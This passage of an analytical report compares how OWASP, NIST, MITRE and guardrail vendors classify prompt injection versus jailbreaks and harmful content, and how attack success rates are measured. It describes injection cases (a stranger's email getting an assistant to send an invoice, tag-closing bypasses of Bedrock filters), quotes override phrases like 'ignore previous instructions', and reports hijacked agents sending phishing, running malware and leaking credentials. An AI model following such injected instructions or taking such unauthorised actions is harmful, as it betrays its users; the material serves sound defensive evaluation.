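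None of this depends on whether the text is offensive. An application that blocks every insult can still run an attacker's script contained in a polite summary. Encoding the output correctly would stop the script from running, but it would not remove a racist insult.

Security and harmlessness are easy to confuse because both involve checking the model's output before anyone uses it. Indusface's *OWASP LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling Risks & Mitigations*, a vendor's guide, describes improper output handling as trusting responses without "validation, sanitization, or safety checks", although OWASP's definition doesn't mention safety checks. OWASP adds to the confusion by recommending output filters with "sensitive categories" as a defence against prompt injection. Respan reports that in the 2026 edition, Improper Output Handling covers the unsafe use of output, Misinformation covers output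 that is wrong, and Prompt Injection covers checks on what goes into the model.

The confusion could weaken defences, because Improper Output Handling is one of the few entries with a dependable fix, which is to encode and validate the output. HackerDNA says the entry fell from fifth place to tenth because web developers already know how to do this. A team that reads the entry as a call for moderation could buy a filter and leave out the encoding.

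### The model as component and as actor

In 2026 OWASP also narrowed the LLM list to models that serve as components inside an application. For models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, OWASP directs readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of that list to 9 December 2025.

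The agentic list covers, in order, the hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. No entry is about forbidden text. But cascading failures and rogue agents don't always require an attacker. Here OWASP is closer to Siu and colleagues, who count an agent's unauthorised deletion of a database as a security violation even when nobody attacked.

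The difference between OWASP's LLM and agentic lists is not the difference between harmlessness and security. CyberSaint says the LLM list covers systems that generate content and the agentic list covers systems that take autonomous action. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Wilson similarly describes AI as moving from models that generate content to agents that act. But an email assistant that can only write summaries, which is a component in OWASP's sense, can still have a security failure if it leaks a conversation through an image. A fully equipped agent is an actor, but a user who asks it for a threatening letter is requesting forbidden content, which is a harmlessness problem.

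The boundary between OWASP's two lists is also blurry. Excessive Agency remains on the LLM list, where it rose from sixth to third. Respan illustrates it with an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail, which would give the attacker in case B most of what they need. OWASP acknowledges that many incidents fall on the boundary and advises people to read both lists. Mend.io suggests sorting software by its abilities instead, by asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions and what it can write to. The answers show how much damage a failure could do.

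### How other schemes divide the same failures

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates the attacker's technique from the attacker's aim, so a direct injection can serve any of the aims it lists. One of these is misuse enablement, which means getting round restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for weapon instructions has that aim, but the thief in case B does not. The taxonomy doesn't cover a plain request for a threatening letter, because the user didn't get round any restriction.

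NIST's taxonomy of attacks sorts the two more cleanly than OWASP's list does, but OWASP's readers may never see it. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an appendix that maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks. Invicti lists the nine, and two are NIST documents, but neither is the taxonomy of attacks.

ATLAS, maintained by the non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It lists prompt injection as AML.T0051, with subdivisions for direct and indirect attacks, and jailbreaks separately as AML.T0054. OWASP's 2025 entry calls jailbreaking a form of injection, but a 2026 copy of that entry links to all of these ATLAS listings. It labels the jailbreak link "LLM Jailbreak Injection: Direct", which combines the two names.

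MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, the CWE, lists the flaws in a product that make attacks possible. In a November 2024 version of *CWE-1426*, the entry on improper validation of generative AI output, MITRE describes prompt injection as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses" and tells analysts to look for the root cause. MITRE recommends the old entry for command injection in most cases, the one for code injection where another component runs the model's output, and the one for improper encoding where the product should have encoded that output. A separate entry, CWE-1427, covers applications that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's directions.

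Of these schemes, MITRE's CWE takes the most care to separate an attack from the flaw behind it, but it doesn't separate security failures from content failures in the same way. It defines CWE-1426 as a failure to check that a model's output complies with the intended security, content or privacy policy, so a missing profanity filter and an unencoded script can be the same weakness. This merges the two more thoroughly than anything in OWASP's entry on output handling.

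The AI Vulnerability Database, an open collection of reports on failures in AI systems, sorts the failures by effect into security, ethics and performance. Case B would go under security and the threatening letter under ethics. The web page that makes a summary abusive has effects of both kinds. The database labels all the failures vulnerabilities, a word that security teams normally keep for flaws an attacker can exploit. Anyone who counted its entries without looking at the categories would therefore mix security failures with the other two kinds.

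| Scheme | What it sorts | Jailbreak for weapon instructions | Plain request for a threatening letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list, 2026 | Attacks, flaws and consequences | Prompt Injection | No clear place |
| NIST's taxonomy | Attackers' aims and techniques | Misuse enablement | Outside its scope |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Its own number | Outside its scope |
| MITRE's CWE | Flaws in a product | Depends on the flaw behind it | CWE-1426, if the policy forbids the letter |
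| AI Vulnerability Database | Effects | Ethics, perhaps also security | Ethics |

The placements in the last two columns follow from each scheme's definitions. NIST and ATLAS can separate jailbreaks from other attacks fairly easily because they describe what attackers do and don't cover outputs produced without an attack. OWASP wants to warn developers about everything serious that might go wrong, so it can't limit itself to attacks.

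### Whether an awareness list needs a threat model

OWASP describes its Top 10 as a "standard awareness document", so it could answer complaints about the mixed entries by saying that it never presented the list as a threat model. A threat model sets out what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it and how.

This reply is sound for readers who use the list as a reminder. HackerDNA turned the 2026 edition into a sensible test plan. The tester first lists everything that enters the model's input and marks whatever an outsider can write. The tester then checks the tools and the accounts behind them, since a read-only feature that connects with write permission is a finding even before any attack. After that, the tester plants instructions in documents, follows the output everywhere it goes, tries to reach other customers' files and measures how much computation one request can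 trigger. Jailbreaks in the chat window come last, because they make "the best screenshots and the least valuable findings". The mixed entry did no harm here, but the testers had to order the work from their own knowledge of trust boundaries, since the list gives indirect injection and jailbreaks the same number.

Other people use the list as a requirement. A control in Australia's government security manual, reproduced in *LLM risk mitigation (OWASP top 10)*, requires developers of LLM applications to mitigate the Top 10. CrowdStrike encourages teams to map the entries to their internal controls and risk registers, and CyberSaint says that companies use them to document risk for auditors and boards. Trend Micro's *Securing the Future* reports that the company's product addresses every risk in the 2025 list except Misinformation, which is some evidence that this entry doesn't belong with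 the other nine as far as security tools are concerned.

The reply is much weaker for these uses. A company that has to show it mitigates Prompt Injection could submit a test in which its chatbot refused every jailbreak. The result would be relevant, because OWASP puts jailbreaks in that entry, but it would not show whether a stranger could obtain an invoice by sending an email. An auditor who read the whole entry would probably object, since OWASP also recommends minimal permissions and human approval for risky actions, but an auditor checking only the title might not. OWASP's wording makes this shortcut possible, but it isn't evidence of how many companies take it.

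Respan's advice for reports would remove some of the ambiguity. Respan tells testers to name the feature that makes each risk reachable, to label risks they didn't test as untested, and to record the edition, because LLM06 changed from Excessive Agency in 2025 to Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Testers could remove the ambiguity in the first entry just as easily by reporting injections and jailbreaks on separate lines, under the two numbers that ATLAS already provides.

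## How do guardrail products combine the two?

Companies can buy guardrail services as part of their protection against the risks on OWASP's list. The application sends text to the service, which returns labels or scores. Depending on the settings, the service or the application then blocks the text, masks part of it or only records the result. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google all offer guardrails that check for attacks, but their products relate attacks to harmful content in different ways.

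### Amazon's sixth kind of harmful content

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers guardrails through Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists six categories of harmful content that a guardrail can detect: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. The first five describe what a text contains, whereas a prompt attack is an attempt to do something to the model, and its wording may be polite. AWS's reference page for programmers, *GuardrailContentFilter*, likewise lists prompt attack as one value of a setting for "the harmful category".

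The operator (the company that runs the application) sets a strength for each category, from none to high, and chooses whether a match blocks the text or is only logged. Attacks and insults share one filter. The same guardrail can also contain separate filters for personal data, banned words and forbidden topics, and a check on whether an answer agrees with its source documents.

AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* distinguishes three kinds of prompt attack: jailbreaks, injections and prompt leakage (extracting the system prompt). Its example of an injection is a bank customer who tells the bank's chatbot to forget everything, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. A pizza recipe harms nobody, so the example shows how badly injection fits under harmful content. AWS defines all three attacks as "user prompts", which leaves out the stranger in case B.

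Under some of Bedrock's interfaces, the operator has to put tags around the text that the prompt attack filter should check, because a developer's system prompt looks much like an attack. "You are a banking assistant" is a legitimate instruction, but "You are a chemistry expert", typed by a customer, may be an attempt to replace it. If the operator adds no tags, the other filters check the whole prompt but the prompt attack filter checks nothing. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests that operators may want to tag only the user's question and leave out search results from trusted sources, which saves time and money. That is reasonable for a company's own manuals, but an email assistant whose developer tagged only the user's words would leave a stranger's message unchecked.

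An attacker who knows the tag can inject an early closing tag and put the rest of their text outside the checked area, so AWS recommends a new random ending for the tag on every request.

AWS introduced a second interface on 16 June 2026 that sorts the same failures differently (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Its content filter has only the five categories that actually concern content. Prompt attack is a separate check, with jailbreak, injection and leakage as subcategories that the operator can request individually. AWS explains that an agent may take dozens of steps for a single request, each with its own risks, so one guardrail for everything is hard to scale.

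The new interface returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check. It never blocks anything itself, so any response is up to the application. In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, one text scores 0.6 for jailbreak and 0.2 for prompt leakage, and the operator picks the threshold that counts as a violation. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, an application can run the checks at any point, including before it executes a tool call and after a tool returns a result. A developer could therefore run the injection check on each incoming email and the violence check on each finished letter. The older interface still exists, and it still classifies prompt attacks as a kind of harmful content.

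### Why Meta dropped its injection label

Meta's Prompt Guard is a small model that developers can download and run themselves. It takes a string of up to 512 tokens and returns a label. It has no labels for hate or violence, because Meta has a separate classifier, Llama Guard, for harmful content.

The first version, described in Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), had three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. The injection label covered commands that seem out of place, such as a sentence on a web page asking the model to recommend one product over all others. The jailbreak label covered explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. Meta's example of a jailbreak, which Damianakis and Psounis would class as an injection, tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and show its system prompt.

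Meta advised developers to act only on the jailbreak label for users' messages, because users need freedom in how they talk to an application. For text from third parties, it advised acting on both of the classifier's labels, because a web page has little reason to contain anything like a prompt and a hidden command there can harm the user. The classifier's input did not include the source of the text, so developers had to decide which labels to act on based on where the text came from.

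This design suits case B better than a filter that treats all text alike, but it is hard to apply to email. People write business emails largely to make requests, so a label that flags any request would flag much of the legitimate email. A label that ignores polite requests would miss the theft of the invoice.

Meta removed the injection label in version 2, leaving only benign and malicious. In the model card, which accompanies Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), Meta says that trying to detect text that might cause unintended instruction-following proved "too broad to be useful". A text now counts as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, even if it is harmless or unlikely to work.

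By this definition, the bare sentence "Ignore your previous instructions" is malicious. A plain request for weapon instructions is benign, as are the request for a threatening letter in case A, which overrides nothing, and the stranger's email in case B, which simply asks for an invoice. Version 2 therefore detects one technique, which attackers use in both jailbreaks and injections. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still defines jailbreaks and injections separately and describes the model as detecting both, but the sample code prints the result as a "Jailbreak Score". A developer who wants to catch harmful requests also needs Llama Guard, and one who worries about injections phrased as ordinary requests needs a defence other than these two models.

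### How Microsoft and Google divide attacks

Microsoft's Prompt Shields sorts attacks by who wrote the text. It has one detector for user prompt attacks, in which a user tries to get round the system's rules, and another for document attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in an email, file or web page. For each detector, the operator can block a match or only annotate it, and the response shows separately whether the service detected an attack and whether it filtered the text.

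The subtypes of user attack are all techniques, such as role-play, fake conversations and encoded text. The subtypes of document attack include the same techniques but also the attacker's aims, such as fraud, spreading malware, stealing data and making the model unusable. Microsoft's example is a document containing an instruction to announce on the company's blog that its security has been breached. The instruction doesn't include the phrase "ignore previous instructions", so Prompt Shields is meant to catch roughly the kind of injection that Meta gave up on labelling. Operators can also turn on spotlighting, which encodes documents before the model reads them so that it treats them as less trustworthy. This lengthens the input, and the model occasionally mentions the encoding to users, which can confuse them.

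Microsoft separates harmful content from both kinds of attack and divides it into four categories with adjustable severity levels: hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. But it sells protection against them together. Prompt Shields is part of Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft now offers as part of Foundry Safety. Its guardrail settings list the four content categories alongside user attacks, indirect attacks, personal data and copyrighted material, and Microsoft describes the classifiers behind the list as designed to detect harmful content. Microsoft's older *Quickstart* introduction presented Prompt Shields as a way to stop systems from "generating harmful or inappropriate content", which doesn't cover an attack that steals an invoice. The labels are now clearer than Microsoft's descriptions of them, although the result of the user-attack check still appears under the name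 "jailbreak".

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes Google's product, Model Armor, as having a "responsible AI" filter for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit text and dangerous content. Separate filters look for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, malicious web addresses, and prompt injection and jailbreaks. Google defines injection and jailbreaking separately, much as AWS does, but detects them with one filter, which returns a single result, "pi_and_jailbreak", according to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*. From that result alone, an operator can't tell whether a customer asked for a napalm recipe or a web page contained instructions for taking the customer's files.

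Operators configure Model Armor through templates, which set the confidence level at which each filter reports a match. They can also log matches without blocking anything, which Google recommends as a start. Google suggests that a very sensitive setting may suit injection and jailbreak detection where a missed attack would do serious harm, but not ordinary content filtering, where it would block too much harmless text. This is sensible advice, but injection and jailbreak detection share one threshold, even though a missed injection can do far more harm than a missed jailbreak in an email assistant.

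### Cases A and B in one configuration

In *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor*, Justin Poehnelt gives the code for an assistant much like the one in cases A and B. When the assistant requests an email, a small program fetches it and sends the text to Model Armor. If any filter except the one for sensitive data finds a match, the program raises an error and the email never reaches the model. If the sensitive-data filter finds something, such as a password, the program replaces it with a label and passes on the rest.

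In his test email, he tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, print its system prompt and forward all user data to an attacker. The response he prints shows a high-confidence match for injection and jailbreak and a medium-confidence match for dangerous content. The program would have raised the same error, "Security Violation: Content blocked", for an email that contained only a racist joke, so an employee who saw only that message wouldn't know whether the email was an attempt to steal data or just offensive.

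In case A, the user types his request for a threatening letter, and the application submits it to Model Armor as a user prompt. Google's harassment category includes threats against another individual, so the filter may well match the request. If the request is worded too mildly to reach the threshold, the application can still submit the finished letter as a model response for the filter to check. The letter contains nearly all the information needed to classify it as harassment. The injection and jailbreak filter should find nothing, since the user hasn't tried to override any rule.

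In case B, the program submits the body of the stranger's email. Poehnelt's program puts it in "userPromptData", the same field that would hold a message from the user. The request in the email might match only the injection and jailbreak filter, which Google updated on 12 November 2026 to catch more indirect injections, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*. But an honest customer who has lost an invoice could send exactly the same sentence, so no threshold could separate the two.

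The developer could also submit the outgoing message to Model Armor before the assistant sends it. The sensitive-data filter might then recognise the bank account number on the invoice and stop the theft. But it would also stop the user from sending the same invoice to his accountant, because Model Armor receives no information about who asked for the message or who is entitled to the invoice. It also isn't told whether the assistant can send mail, although an attacker could not use the same email to steal anything this way from an assistant that can only read. Poehnelt therefore recommends read-only access wherever it is enough, and human approval before the assistant sends anything.

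### What the operator can tell the filter

The products differ in how much of this information they accept.

| Product | Harmful content | Attacks | Sensitive data | What the operator can supply besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, older interface | Five categories | A sixth category of harmful content | Own filter | Tags showing which text to check |
| Bedrock, newer interface | Five categories | Own check with three subcategories | Own check | A role for each message |
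| Prompt Guard 1 | Left to Llama Guard | Injection or jailbreak | None | Nothing |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Left to Llama Guard | Malicious | None | Nothing |
| Microsoft's guardrails | Four categories | User attacks and document attacks | Own filter | Source of the text; with Task Adherence, also the conversation, tools and planned action |
| Model Armor | Four categories and child abuse material | One joint result | Own filter | Whether the text is a prompt or a response |

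A developer can fill some of the gaps by treating texts differently before or after the check. Meta gave advice of this kind for Prompt Guard 1, and a Model Armor customer could write a stricter template for emails than for chat. Google also added detection designed for emails, documents and files from its Workspace office software on 9 October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. An instruction in a document can reasonably be treated as more suspicious than one in a chat, but knowing that a text is an email doesn't establish who is allowed to have the invoice.

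Microsoft's Task Adherence feature, still in preview, comes closest to supplying what case B needs. The application sends it the assistant's available tools, the tool calls the assistant plans to make, and the messages so far, each marked as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. The service reports whether the planned calls mismatch the user's request and, if so, gives a reason. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for a new project proposal and the assistant plans to share the document with outsiders. The service flags this because the user didn't ask for the document to be shared.

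Case B is similar. The only request to send the invoice came from a tool result, so Task Adherence ought to flag the call. It ought not to flag case A, because the user asked for a threatening letter and the assistant is writing one. A harassment filter should catch case A and pass case B. Microsoft lets an operator put both checks in one guardrail, and these cases are a good reason to do so, because neither check can replace the other.

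Even without an attacker, Task Adherence would flag an assistant that planned to change a customer's data plan when the customer had only asked how much data he had used. This makes it a check on authority in roughly Siu and colleagues' sense, covering mistakes as well as attacks. It is still incomplete by their standard because the request has no field for permissions. If the user had told the assistant to deal with anything that needed an answer, sending the invoice might look like part of the task, and the service would have no record of who was entitled to it. The service also examines the stranger's email, so a more careful attacker could try to make the transfer look like something the user wanted.

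An operator has to switch such checks on in the right places. Microsoft's agent guardrails can inspect the user's input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output, but only where the operator has set a control. A guardrail assigned to an agent also replaces the one on the underlying model, so an operator who sets up violence detection only for the agent's inputs and outputs leaves its tool calls unscanned. Microsoft offers a guided setup in which the operator answers questions about what the agent does and gets recommendations based on the answers, such as task adherence or checks on code. This is probably more useful than a better definition to customers who don't know the difference between a jailbreak and an injection.

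### Why vendors sell them together

The strongest practical reason for vendors to offer one interface is that a large company may run dozens of applications and want the same minimum protection in all of them. Microsoft advertises that customers can define guardrails once and apply them to models, agents, tool calls and outputs. Google's "floor settings" set minimum requirements for every template in a project, and since October 2026 customers have also been able to make particular filters compulsory through organisation-wide policies. Kong, which makes gateway software for companies' AI traffic, applies a single Model Armor template to all inspections for consistency, according to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*. By default, its plugin submits only the last chat message, so a document earlier in the conversation may go unchecked despite the shared template.

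A shared interface also reduces code and delay. One request to Model Armor returns the results of all its active filters, whereas an application that used a different supplier for each filter would have to call several services. Delay matters because the check may run at every step an agent takes. Partly for this reason, Meta made a smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, which classifies a full-length input in about 19 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 92 for the larger version. A common system can also help security teams and developers see the same attacks. Microsoft sends detected injection attacks to its security software, Defender, and shows the alerts to developers in the tool where they build the application.

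These are good reasons to inspect content at one point and set policy in one place, but none of them requires a common label. AWS's newer interface keeps the convenience while returning separate scores for jailbreaks and injections in a single response.

Pillar Security, a smaller vendor, wrote in December 2025 that some of the confusion was intentional because simpler terms make marketing easier. It complained that some product pages promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Its example of an attack is an email asking the assistant to include the subject lines of the user's last ten messages in its reply. Pillar argues that this request fits an email assistant's normal work, whereas jailbreakers have to overcome the model's training and often leave recognisable traces. Superagent (2025), another smaller vendor, similarly complains that content safety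 keeps conversations appropriate but doesn't keep an agent's actions safe.

Both companies sell alternatives, so they gain if customers distrust general-purpose filters. Pillar also offers no evidence about anyone's intentions, and AWS, Meta and Google all publish separate definitions of injection and jailbreaking. The complaint is more convincing when applied to sales material. In a guide for executives, Google Cloud groups prompt injection, data leakage and harmful content as one new class of security challenge. A buyer who reads only that guide could easily take a good hate-speech filter as evidence that his mailbox is safe.

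## What does a single attack success rate measure?

Buyers who want more than a vendor's description of a product can ask for the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that achieved the goal they set. But the goal varies, so the rate may measure how often a model gave napalm instructions in one test and how often it forwarded an invoice in another.

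### What counts as a success

Some tests count harmful answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compiled 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse to carry out. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide while writing requests that would break laws or widely held norms. One of their seven subject categories is harassment and bullying, which would cover the threatening letter in case A. For a behaviour y, an attack method g produces N test prompts x₁ to x_N, and its success rate against a model f is

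ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here f_T(xᵢ) is the model's reply to a prompt, T tokens long, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The formula has no term for tools, data or permissions, so only the text of the reply matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing T could shift success rates by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so they fixed T at 512.

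In HarmBench's category "Cybercrime & Unauthorized Intrusion", a successful attack means that the model helped its user attack somebody else's computer. The application running the model was not harmed, even though the category's name sounds like security. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) accurately describes HarmBench's main purpose as measuring how robustly a model refuses harmful requests.

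Other tests count how often an agent carries out an attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attackers' goals, which are hidden in emails, web pages and other data that the agent reads as it works. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. After each run, a short program inspects the mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

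Case B could be added to the office suite almost unchanged. One of the travel agency goals is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, which a classifier for harmful answers would not flag.

AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that does nothing would score zero on attack success. In one test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter cut the success of a fixed attack to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An agent's lack of skill can also lower the attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

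Many developers use tools that test both the security of an application and the harmlessness of a model's outputs. Nvidia's garak, which its makers call a vulnerability scanner, probes for toxic text and jailbreaks as well as prompt injection and data leakage. Another popular tool, promptfoo, has a guide to jailbreaks and prompt injection for security teams, with sample tests for both. But its makers keep the tests in separate files and criticise OWASP for grouping the two attacks. They also blame several breaches in 2025 on organisations that defended against both attacks in the same way. Their two examples, flaws in the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, were injections, but the guide contains no evidence that anyone had mistaken them for jailbreaks.

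### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a tester runs 200 tests on each of two email assistants, 150 for forbidden content and 50 for injection.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Content tests failed | 30 of 150 (20%) | 5 of 150 (3.3%) |
| Injection tests failed | 0 of 50 (0%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All tests failed | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

Both assistants have an attack success rate of 15%. System A is too willing to write threatening letters, but it followed none of the instructions injected through strangers' emails. System B rarely writes anything offensive, but it followed half of the injected instructions.

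The combined rate is a weighted average, R = w × r(content) + (1 − w) × r(injection), and the tester set w at 0.75 by choosing how many tests of each kind to run. With 100 tests of each kind and the same failure rates, A would score 10% and B about 27%. The choice of w may have little to do with risk. A harmful request takes one sentence to write, whereas an injection test needs a simulated mailbox, some tools and an innocent task, so a large test suite can easily end up with far more harmful requests than injection tests.

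System A's attack success rate of zero does not prove that it is immune either. An assistant that followed 5% of such injections would have about a one in thirteen chance of passing all 50 tests.

A success rate that covers only injection still averages over different attacker's tasks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), reports tests of indirect injection against agents, which it calls "hijacking", on an agent running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate over five tasks was 57%. The mildest task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email away the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. Success rates differed greatly between tasks, and running a malicious script was both easy to bring about and very serious. A company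 can't tell from the average whether it faces stray emails or ransom demands.

The success rate also depends on how much the user's own task leaves to the agent's judgement, which *AutoDojo* uses to group tasks. In attacks on an undefended banking agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 66.7% for the tasks that left the most open, 23.2% for the middle group and 13.9% for fully specified tasks. A tester who wrote more precise user tasks would therefore have made the same agent look safer. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) also argues that aggregate rates are insufficient, after finding several separate attack routes, including injected text that read like a normal workflow and instructions in reusable files that carried over between contexts.

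The strength of the attacks and the number of attempts also affect the result. The strongest existing attack on the Claude agent worked 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then designed attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of the five tasks instead of one, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is practically 100% for p = 0.57 and k = 25. The average reached only 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others succeeded quickly.

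### The DeepSeek tests of 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days Cisco published a test of it with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench and ran an algorithm that searched for a jailbreak for each. It found one for all 50, a success rate of 100%. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism gives 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

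Cisco counted the percentage of behaviours for which it found a jailbreak, so one success per behaviour was enough, however many prompts the algorithm had tried. The HarmBench formula averages over all the test prompts. Cisco's 100% therefore doesn't mean that R1 would answer every harmful request, though Cisco's phrase "failed to block a single harmful prompt" may suggest that it would. The result is good evidence that a persistent user could get nearly any forbidden answer out of R1, and that this was much harder with o1. It isn't evidence that R1 was worse than Llama 3.1, because on 50 prompts the difference between 96% and 100% is two prompts.

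The test also involved no agent, no tools and no text from a third party, so it can't show whether a stranger could use an email to steal anything from an assistant running R1. Cisco nevertheless used both "security" and "safety" to describe the result, writing that "our security assessment reveals critical safety flaws". Fortune (2025) reported big holes in the chatbot's "security safeguards". Futurism called it a security test, while Capacity Media called it a safety test. Two readers commenting under Cisco's post discussed things Cisco hadn't measured. One supposed that hackers had probably already exploited the data of people who had switched to DeepSeek, and the other replied in effect that R1 was more secure than o1 because people could run it on their own hardware.

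DJ Sampath, a Cisco executive quoted in Futurism, gave a better reason for businesses to care. He said that once a company puts a model into a complex system, jailbreaks can have downstream effects that increase the company's liability and business risk. That may be true, but a tester would have to attack such a system to find out how often it happens.

Later that year, CAISI reported the two kinds of attack separately in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of them about capability. In the hijacking tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. In the jailbreaking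 tests, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

The figure of 12 is a ratio, and NIST's summary doesn't give the rates behind it. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports the rates for one task, stealing two-factor login codes. DeepSeek R1 attempted it in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%. Unlike Cisco's results, these support the security claim that a company whose agent ran on DeepSeek was more exposed to attacks by strangers. They don't show how often real attackers would succeed against that company.

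The two measurements agreed in this instance. The jailbreaking gap, 94% against 8%, is also a ratio of about 12, so anyone who took Cisco's result as a sign of weak resistance to injection would have guessed right. This supports a combined score, but results from one developer's models can't establish a general rule.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a more recent evaluation, found a less clear pattern in a Chinese model released in June 2026. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked, though CAISI had selected the best of 31 for each attacker's task and each route (email, calendar event or document). When an automated attacker searched for new attacks on one task, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other models with downloadable weights, but not as long as the closed American ones. The results on harmful requests were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious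 questions about hacking, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to help on 10 tasks that involved developing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI also notes that anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can remove its refusal behaviour. An attacker who emails someone else's assistant can't modify the model, and the assistant's owner has no reason to remove its resistance to injection. The hijacking result is therefore still useful to a company that deploys the model.

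### A competition with four kinds of violation

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 simulated settings, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The paper calls all the attacks prompt injections and counts all the successes as policy violations, but the organisers distinguished four kinds of violation. The table gives the success rates in per cent. They are higher than 62,000 divided by 1.8 million because the paper calculates them per user session rather than per attack.

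| Violation | All attacks | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | 15.9 | 36.8 | 4.2 |
| Leaking confidential information | 17.1 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Prohibited content | 8.9 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0 | Not tested | 7.0 |
| Any violation | 12.7 | 27.1 | 5.7 |

Producing prohibited content, which includes scams, copyrighted text and malicious code, is mostly a harmlessness failure, while a leak is a security failure. The overall success rate of 12.7% combines the two. It also combines direct attacks with indirect ones, which succeeded almost five times as often. If the totals are weighted averages, about two-thirds of the sessions were direct attacks. If two-thirds had been indirect instead, the same success rates would have produced an overall figure of about 20%.

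Prohibited actions are harder to sort. In one setting, the agent shops for a user it knows is 14, and the attacker tries to make it buy a gun. The obvious attacker is the user, so the failure resembles case A with a purchase in place of a letter, although the agent also does something its operator has forbidden. If a stranger's web page made an adult's agent buy the same gun, the failure would resemble case B. Counting actions separately from words doesn't distinguish these two failures, which is why the columns for direct and indirect attacks are useful. Those columns aren't sufficient either, because a direct attack can also be a plain breach of confidentiality, as in another example where a user talks a medical assistant into revealing a different patient's records.

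The competition also gives some support to testing everything together. One attack contained a slot for any harmful task, such as scamming a neighbour, and it produced violations in 58% of all settings with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Testers who find such a technique should try it on both content and actions, though they can still report the results separately.

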